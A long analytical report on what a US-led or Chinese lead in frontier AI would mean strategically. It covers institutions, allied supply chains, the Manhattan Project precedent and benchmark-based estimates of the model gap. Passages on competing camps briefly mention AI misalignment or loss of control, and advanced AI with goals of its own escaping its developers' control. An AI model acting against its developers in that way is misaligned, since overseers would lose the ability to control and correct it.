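# A US-led allied AI project and a Chinese state programme: what a lead in frontier AI would do to the strategic balance

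## What a lead in AI means, and why it might matter between states

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many people in Washington and Silicon Valley treat the contest as a race that one country will win. An AI project led by the United States and its allies could move clearly ahead of a programme run by the Chinese state. The allies would then have systems that China would lack for months, or perhaps years. What could the allies do with them in that time?

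Neither project exists in full. Private companies build the leading American systems, and a single national effort is still a proposal. The best-known version came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Claims about what a clear lead would do are therefore mostly inferences from assumptions that can be only partly checked against history and present-day measurements.

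*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), openly assumes that AI will soon match people across the board or already does, without forecasting when. It divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue the technology, one is close to having it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. A clear lead corresponds to the third phase. CNAS adds that the phases might blur, because the technology may arrive gradually and out of sight. A government could therefore be ahead or behind without knowing it.

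### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, so which systems count changes as models improve. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, describing a photograph and drafting a contract. *Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run these models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, such as the Nvidia AI chips that fill some data centres.

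*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A firm could give such a system a tax lawyer's job this week and a programmer's the next. Definitions vary. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in its podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that he also expects AGI to improve itself a lot with little human involvement. This matters because a system that improves itself could make a small lead grow.

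*Superintelligence* here means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). One such system could design weapons better than the best weapons laboratory and plan better than the best general staff. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories think it could come within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and compute, but that other researchers doubt it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition, and would rather ask what such a system could not do. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's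 models to superintelligence, so his conclusions about AGI are stronger claims than they look.

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Between nuclear powers, it depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's. The United States also has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade as long as some North Korean weapons would survive to be used in retaliation.

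A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority for one side to impose its preferred outcomes and keep that position. A state would have one if it could disable every nuclear weapon its rival owned, dictate terms, and stop the rival from ever rebuilding. The United States falls well short of this with North Korea. It has an enormous lead in almost every measure of power but has not coerced the Kim government into giving up its nuclear weapons.

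### Four kinds of lead

People measure an AI lead in months or in capability. A six-month lead means a larger capability gap when models are improving faster. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, the capability gap could widen even while the lead in months stays constant.

A country can also be ahead in different things. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND dispute the idea of one race with one finish line. They count at least five US-China contests, including the races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. When discussing a lead between states, it helps to distinguish four things.

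A lead in **models** means having the most capable system, and this is what most talk of an AI race refers to. Outsiders see only part of this lead. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, for *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, that China operates models it does not release, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The lead also depends on keeping the better system from the other side, but AI companies sell access to their models or publish them outright, which governments do not do with nuclear weapons.

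The United States has a wide lead in compute. Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 percent of global AI compute, while the Chinese share is around 10 percent. He regards this, rather than the quality of American models, as the country's most significant advantage. More compute gives a country the means to train larger models and serve more users, but the country still has to do both.

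**Adoption.** A country can own the best models but make little use of them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon in which spreading AI through the economy matters more than reaching AGI first. China may be stronger on this measure. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says China has an advantage in deployment because of central coordination and a public far more willing to accept AI than Western publics are. The essay is part of a series meant to challenge conventional wisdom, and attitude surveys are weak evidence of use, so its claims are a reason to doubt an American lead in adoption but don't prove a Chinese one.

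**Fielded military capability** is what armed forces have bought, tested and trained with. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones quickly and writing swarm tactics into its military doctrine. This does not show how well the drones would fight, but it does show that an army can deploy them without waiting for the world's best AI model. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, operators and many organisational decisions before it becomes a weapon.

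Suppose an American developer trains a model that is a year ahead of any Chinese model at planning drone attacks. If American forces have few drones to connect it to, and China has many drones with a weaker model and practised crews, China could have the stronger force for most of that year. The American lead in models would not yet have changed what either side could do to the other.

### Three answers

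CNAS names five channels through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), and downstream political effects. Misalignment or loss of control could hurt the leader first. Writers disagree about how much power these channels could shift, how fast, and at what risk.

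One camp holds that a lead could be decisive and that democracies must therefore hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a version of it the same year. On this view, the leading project would first automate the development of AI, then use the improved systems to automate the development of other technologies, including weapons. A rival that is months behind in models could then find itself years behind in the technologies those models develop. People who expect this see slowing down as reckless. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes this warning and disputes it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Aschenbrenner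 and Amodei among those who take the pursuit of decisive advantage seriously, but rejects the strategy on the ground that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so the state that wins the race might not control what it has built.

Others accept much of that premise but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let one state command the rest, the rest have strong reason to stop it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any bid for dominance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because the assumptions that motivate it also make it dangerous. The other concern is accidents. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety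 and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable.

The third camp thinks that a lead is real but limited. Fearon argues that it would not free either country from the threat of the other's nuclear weapons. Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs) that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, adds in *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (RAND, 2026) that even the strongest AI powers will depend on others for resources, inputs and markets. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to sort nations into stronger and weaker, but perhaps later than enthusiasts claim, because the gains come from applying it to thousands of separate tasks.

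The third answer has the best evidence today. Experience shows that nuclear weapons protect weak states and that new technology takes time to spread. But all this evidence comes from a world without superintelligence, and some analysts think much smaller advances could matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead would be most dangerous on Fearon's ground.

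Even if the third answer is correct, the second still matters, because governments act on what they believe. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries who fear a dramatic shift of power towards the United States might take extreme preventive action, even if such a shift is technically impossible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the all-out race and its dangers to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

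### What the answers depend on

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which treats the disagreement as a set of open factual questions. Clark (2026) summarises it in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI*; he co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the policy. The strategy is built around five uncertainties, and which policies are favoured depends on how each one resolves.

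| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger proximity:** is AI close to the point where its risks outweigh its benefits? | Buy time, build defences, invest in resilience | The case for faster development grows |
| **Coexistence feasibility:** can people and advanced AI reach a stable balance? | Building and deploying advanced AI looks better | Restrain or suppress it, or protect people some other way |
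| **Restraint feasibility:** can people cooperate to hold AI development back? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
| **Decisive strategic advantage:** can one actor gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense, if the United States can stay dominant | No single actor can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
| **Suppression feasibility:** can technology controls hold back rival or domestic programmes? | Deterring dangerous programmes becomes possible | Others can press ahead whatever anyone else does |

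The case for holding a decisive lead needs more than one favourable answer from this table. It needs decisive advantage to be possible, and it needs coexistence, because otherwise the winner loses control of the AI it won with. It probably also needs suppression, which its advocates stress less. A twelve-month lead runs out after twelve months unless the leader keeps pulling away or uses the time to hold the follower back. A rival would fear being held back, so a policy of holding the lead can end up provoking an attack.

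MAIM also depends on suppression, because threats of sabotage won't deter anyone if sabotage can't stop a project. Fearon and Kahl's argument depends mainly on the answer in the fourth row being "no".

Governments' own estimates of danger matter most for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice between racing and a mutual halt, and finds that a halt can serve a state's self-interest when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. According to the paper, there seems to be little room for such a halt at present, though there are signs that this is changing. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or supremacy very valuable, will keep racing without making any mistake in its reasoning.

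RAND recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action", in which the United States spends now so that it can still choose later. The money would go into AI safety, ways of monitoring frontier systems at home and abroad and of verifying agreements, reform of the security agencies, and helping citizens and firms cope. This is sensible when nobody knows which row of the table will apply. But some options make others harder to choose later. Mitre pointed out in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan-style push might spur China to race, and that a moratorium might let China or another country pull ahead. After two years of such a push, a government could not expect a moratorium to be as available as before.

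RAND also describes seven pure strategies, from American dominance, through joint development with China, to a verified global moratorium. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles one of them, acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. If he is right, the United States is pursuing a lead through rival companies rather than through the single project that most arguments about a decisive lead assume.

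## How close each side is to having a single project

Neither side yet has a single AI project in the full sense, with the best models, the people who build them and most of the country's compute under one authority that decides who can use the results. American companies own their models, and the government's role is limited to coordination. China's best developers are mostly private companies too, although the Communist Party could take charge of them more easily than Washington could take charge of OpenAI.

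If an American company trains a much better model, the Pentagon benefits only once it has a contract, permission to use the model for its intended purposes, and a secure place to run it.

### The United States: rival companies and a coordinating government

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers and researchers, and each decides for itself what to train next. Government funding is small compared with theirs. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion this year.

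Even the Manhattan-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would have left companies to build the models. The commission wanted Congress to fund a drive for AGI through long-term government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's orders the same priority as its most urgent weapons. Congress has not created the programme. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to models.

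The nearest thing the United States has to a national programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes 15 federal agencies working with industry, universities and the national laboratories. Officials compare its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project, but Genesis aims to speed up science with AI, not to build the most capable general model. A typical team might have an AI system propose new materials for a reactor, design the experiments and operate the equipment that tests them.

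*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. That is less than one percent of what the four companies Chan discusses planned to spend in 2026 alone. The Energy Department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, counts 168 projects led by a university, 87 by a national laboratory and only 19 by a company. By November the portfolio had grown to 297 projects, and partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. Genesis gives the government working relationships with AI companies, which a national project would need, but it does not give the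 state a frontier model.

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so in an official document the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot. The signatories agreed to outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for ignoring it, and the companies remain competitors.

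Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee rather than a single AI project. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) says it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, and will report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton, who leads it, is a lawyer and former financial regulator. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

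The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The force's charter leaves risk management mainly to industry, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group will consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. The White House has published few details and no budget. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force will not work as a research laboratory. No published document gives it chips or command over the companies. But the charter allows the White House to extend the work or move it to a government agency, so it could lead to a permanent institution.

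Two developments since then also point towards supervised companies. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Democrats also won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and the incoming majority is promising investigations and safety rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, for example, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An administration that wanted a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have to ask this Congress for the money.

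### The allies: essential suppliers with few rights

American companies design the leading AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and equipment that chip factories cannot easily replace. ASML in turn depends on American parts for its machines.

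In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the supply chain for AI from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch without signing, and other countries, including India, joined later. The declaration is a political commitment to cooperate on trusted supply chains, and it creates no shared laboratory, common budget or court. Because it is not a treaty, the main risk for a member that let its companies sell to China would be a quarrel with Washington.

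The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October 2026, has even less to do with a joint project. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the members pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing, try new ways of funding science, and support young scientists. The members include Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, but not the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes the chips. A group planning to build frontier AI together would be unlikely to leave out those two.

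Allies' access to the most capable models depends mostly on the American companies that build them. The British government's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. It can warn a developer about what it finds but cannot stop the release. If an American company decides a model is too dangerous for general sale and offers it only to selected customers, no treaty entitles an ally to access it.

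Legally binding obligations come from commercial contracts and national export laws. When the Dutch government refuses ASML a licence to ship a machine to China, ASML has to obey. Allied governments can therefore help hold China back, but they have little say over what American companies build.

### China: a national plan and many competing companies

China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and wants to lead the world in the field by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 aims to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the economic targets for 2030 as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. Using a modest model to reduce factory defects would serve this plan as well as a laboratory breakthrough would.

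The state also spends heavily. RAND describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, local state-backed laboratories, and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. Chan also cites a new $138 billion state venture fund, but robotics is only one of its main targets, so most of the money may never reach frontier model developers. But RAND found that the authorities had allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently, and it credits private firms with most of the industry's growth.

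DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are three of those firms. They are private, but they can't defy the party for long. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. In 2020 regulators blocked the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticised them, and the next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. Ma was back in favour by February 2025, when he and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with private entrepreneurs. Moonshot is a younger company with Alibaba among its investors, so the party can also put pressure on it through Alibaba. This record shows that the party can punish and direct companies, but not that it has combined their AI research.

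Most of the public evidence suggests that China has no secret or central effort to build AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to have AI used across the economy rather than to build AGI, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about pursuing AGI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) relays the same view from an expert at a leading Chinese university. That is weak evidence, because the expert is unnamed and might not know about a secret programme or be free to mention it. The behaviour of the industry is more persuasive. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes some 5,100 AI firms fighting price wars while provinces compete with each other. A government that had gathered its best people into one project would have little reason to let this continue.

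China's shortage of chips is also evidence against a secret project. Alibaba, one of the largest investors in Chinese AI, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. A secret project on the scale of an American frontier laboratory would have to take a large share of China's advanced chips from companies that already complain of having too few. Those companies would then probably stop releasing competitive models, but they are still releasing them.

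China's semiconductor industry is the best evidence that Beijing can run a large central programme, partly in secret, when it considers a technology vital. Chan calls the country's drive for self-sufficiency in chips a "Manhattan Project-like program". Huawei coordinates the chip factories and the toolmakers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that ASML is barred from selling to China. Reuters revealed the prototype in December 2025, months after the team had finished it. However, Beijing has not visibly chosen to do the same for AGI.

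The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees more central direction than Chan does. Its joint report, published in November under two Republican chairmen, finds that Beijing is using state policy and capital to spread *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in order to make other countries dependent on them. This may be right, but it is not evidence of a hidden AGI project, which would be unlikely to publish its models unless the authorities were holding better ones back.

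China probably has no central AGI project on the American scale. A smaller effort, such as a military laboratory testing new training methods on a few thousand chips, could exist without outsiders noticing. Beijing could also order its companies to merge their work faster than Washington could. But it would still have the same shortage of chips, and it would give up the competition between them that produced much of the industry's progress.

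### What happened to Britain in the atomic partnership

The United States has shared a decisive weapons project with an ally before. Britain was ahead at the start. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to take the idea seriously. By early 1943 the American effort was much larger, and the Americans were sharing less information with Britain. Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange that August in the Quebec Agreement.

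The agreement gave Britain formal rights. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to a third party. A committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian oversaw the partnership. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange results freely, but sharing information about the design and operation of the large plants required separate arrangements. British scientists went to Los Alamos, but the United States kept control of the factories, the fissile material and the finished bombs. Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, so we don't know whether a refusal would have stopped it.

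A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew that the Quebec Agreement existed, because the two leaders had kept it secret and Roosevelt had never sent it to the Senate. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, gave up its right of consent in 1948, and tested its first weapon in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb without American help.

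The partnership also leaked. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, an American, both passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so leaving the British out would not have kept the secret. Stalin knew about the project before President Truman hinted at it in July 1945, and after Hiroshima he put far more resources into his own.

The comparison with AI fails in at least one important way. Britain left the Manhattan Project with knowledge but no bombs, whereas an ally that had a copy of a trained model and enough chips could keep using it after the partnership ended. An AI version of the McMahon Act would cut the ally off from the next model rather than the current one. The harm to the ally would depend on how fast the models were improving.

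### Three designs for an allied project

**One national project with allied suppliers.** Washington would bring the leading companies into one programme, by contract or by compulsion, and the allies would sell it chips and machines. The president would control the models, within whatever limits Congress and the courts could enforce. The allies could resist a decision only by stopping supplies, which would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands objected to an American cyberattack planned with the new model, it could hold up machines for future chip factories, but the model would already be running on existing chips. Fewer people would hold the main secrets than today, and the government could vet them all, but one spy or successful intrusion could expose nearly everything. Suppliers would also learn a good deal from the size of the orders.

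Beijing would probably see this design as a bid for dominance, whatever Washington announced. Mitre's warning that a Manhattan-style push might spur China to race applies more to this design than to the other two.

In **a consortium with shared control**, several governments would pay for the data centres, send staff and decide together what to train and how to use it. Each founding member could have a veto over military use. The Quebec Agreement suggests that such a veto gives little protection if one member holds everything needed to act alone. If the model ran only in Nevada and Japan refused to approve its use in a crisis over Taiwan, a president who thought the war depended on it could order the operators to go ahead. The members could make this harder by splitting the cryptographic keys between capitals or keeping part of the hardware in different countries, although a determined host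 might still find a way around both. They would also need a published treaty and matching American legislation, so that a later Congress would know what commitments it was breaking if it ended the arrangement.

Each new member would add people and networks that could leak secrets, and its security service might be weaker than the others. Strict rules about who sees what would reduce leaks but slow the research, as they did in 1943. Beijing's reaction is harder to predict. A project that several cautious governments can veto would look less threatening than one that answers to a single president, provided that Beijing believes the vetoes are real. But Beijing could just as easily see an alliance forming against it, especially if Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, were a member.

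**Separate firms under common rules** is the design closest to the present arrangement. The companies would keep their models and continue to compete, while allied governments agreed on standards for security, pre-release testing and breach reporting. The White House Accord is a weak, purely American version, and a law like Trahan's bill would be a stronger one. Each government could ban a model on its own territory, but none could stop the American military from using a model it had bought. The developer might refuse to allow that use if its contract let it.

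Secrets would leak most easily here, because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods and sell access to their models, and thieves can target the firm with the worst security. Beijing would see commercial rivals rather than a war effort, which is the least alarming of the three cases, and Chinese companies could hope to stay close behind. But Beijing could not be sure this would last, because an American president might nationalise the leading company in an emergency. Chinese planners probably allow for that already.

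American institutions at the end of 2026 point towards separate firms under common rules, though a serious crisis could quickly push them towards a national project. Shared control with allies is the least likely of the three arrangements, because Washington would have to give up authority over technology that American companies already have. Allies who want more than a supplier's role would do best to ask for it while the United States still needs their chips and machines. Britain negotiated over the atomic bomb project in 1943, after losing its early lead, and the rights it won did not last long beyond the war.

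## How far apart American and Chinese models are today

An allied project would start with the lead that American companies already have. That lead was probably six or seven months in late 2026, but published estimates range from a couple of weeks to nine months, mainly because people measure different things.

Most estimates of the gap use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to an American and a Chinese model, and can report the gap as a difference in score or as a lag in time. To calculate the lag, they find the American model that scored about as well as the Chinese one and count the months between the two releases.

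### Gaps in percent

The smallest estimates of the gap are expressed as percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". The figure compares ratings based on users' preferences. People put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they like better, and these votes determine the models' ratings much as game results determine chess players' ratings.

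In such a system, only the difference in points between two ratings is meaningful, not the percentage gap. At a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, that 56 percent would stay the same, but the gap between the ratings would fall to 1.6 percent.

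In October the state-owned China Daily reported a newer gap of around 3 percent, citing Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. His figure is based on benchmark scores rather than votes. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores. On LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model got 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3 percent of the American score.

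Lea had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported his June figure of 6 percent. The trend is good evidence that Chinese developers have improved quickly at this kind of test, but weaker evidence of parity, since DeepSeek's model came sixth and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. The size of the gap also depends on how it is calculated. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points out of 100 and the American one missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 percent larger. Neither percentage shows how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

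### Lags in months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The range is wide partly because the lag depends on when models are released. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. The main Chinese releases of that autumn, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored about the same, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. At the end of December, the best Chinese score was still one that an American company had beaten more than eight months earlier. A lag measured this way grows every day until the next strong Chinese model appears, then drops, so an estimate made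 in the week of a Chinese release will look unusually small.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. Since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 index points. The four months are the age of the closed models that open-weight developers had matched. Gaining the missing 8 points would take them about seven months at the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. The two estimates can both be right if closed models had just improved faster than usual.

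The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school testing. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

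p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 AI models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

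CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, which is a reason to check its work. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly. Reducing ability to a single number is a bigger weakness, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

The best Chinese model changes every few months. In 2025 CAISI judged DeepSeek's earlier models to be behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it in spring 2026, and the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old American model overall, and to a four-month-old one in cyber operations.

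Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

A harder test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an American model seven months older, which was not the best at hacking even when it came out. UK AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open-weight models, but warns that the result does not predict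 whether they will repeat the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### The case of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Until then American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

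They had some evidence. K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking in which people vote on web pages built by models. It was rated 1,679 to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reported, which means voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) also ranked it second on a test of office work, such as preparing spreadsheets from thousands of files. The company keeps those tasks private, so Moonshot could not have trained K3 on them.

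But K3 was well behind the best American models on harder tasks. It solved about 39 percent of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. A week after the announcement, the two governments' institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

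The institutes also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. K3 was still capable of harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line. By that measure, K3 was about as good as expected for a leading Chinese model in July 2026. The surprise came from how well it did on the particular tests people looked at first.

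By September K3 had fallen from third to ninth because American companies had released newer models. On 27 November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the latest Artificial Analysis index scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The older K3 had scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so the 10-point difference does not show a decline. The November scores are comparable with each other, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

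### Why the measurements disagree

An easy test can't show which of two good models is better. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most reached 100 percent functional accuracy, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). For a small business choosing a model to build its website, there may be no gap. Preference votes have a similar limit, because voters can see which page looks better but usually can't check a long proof.

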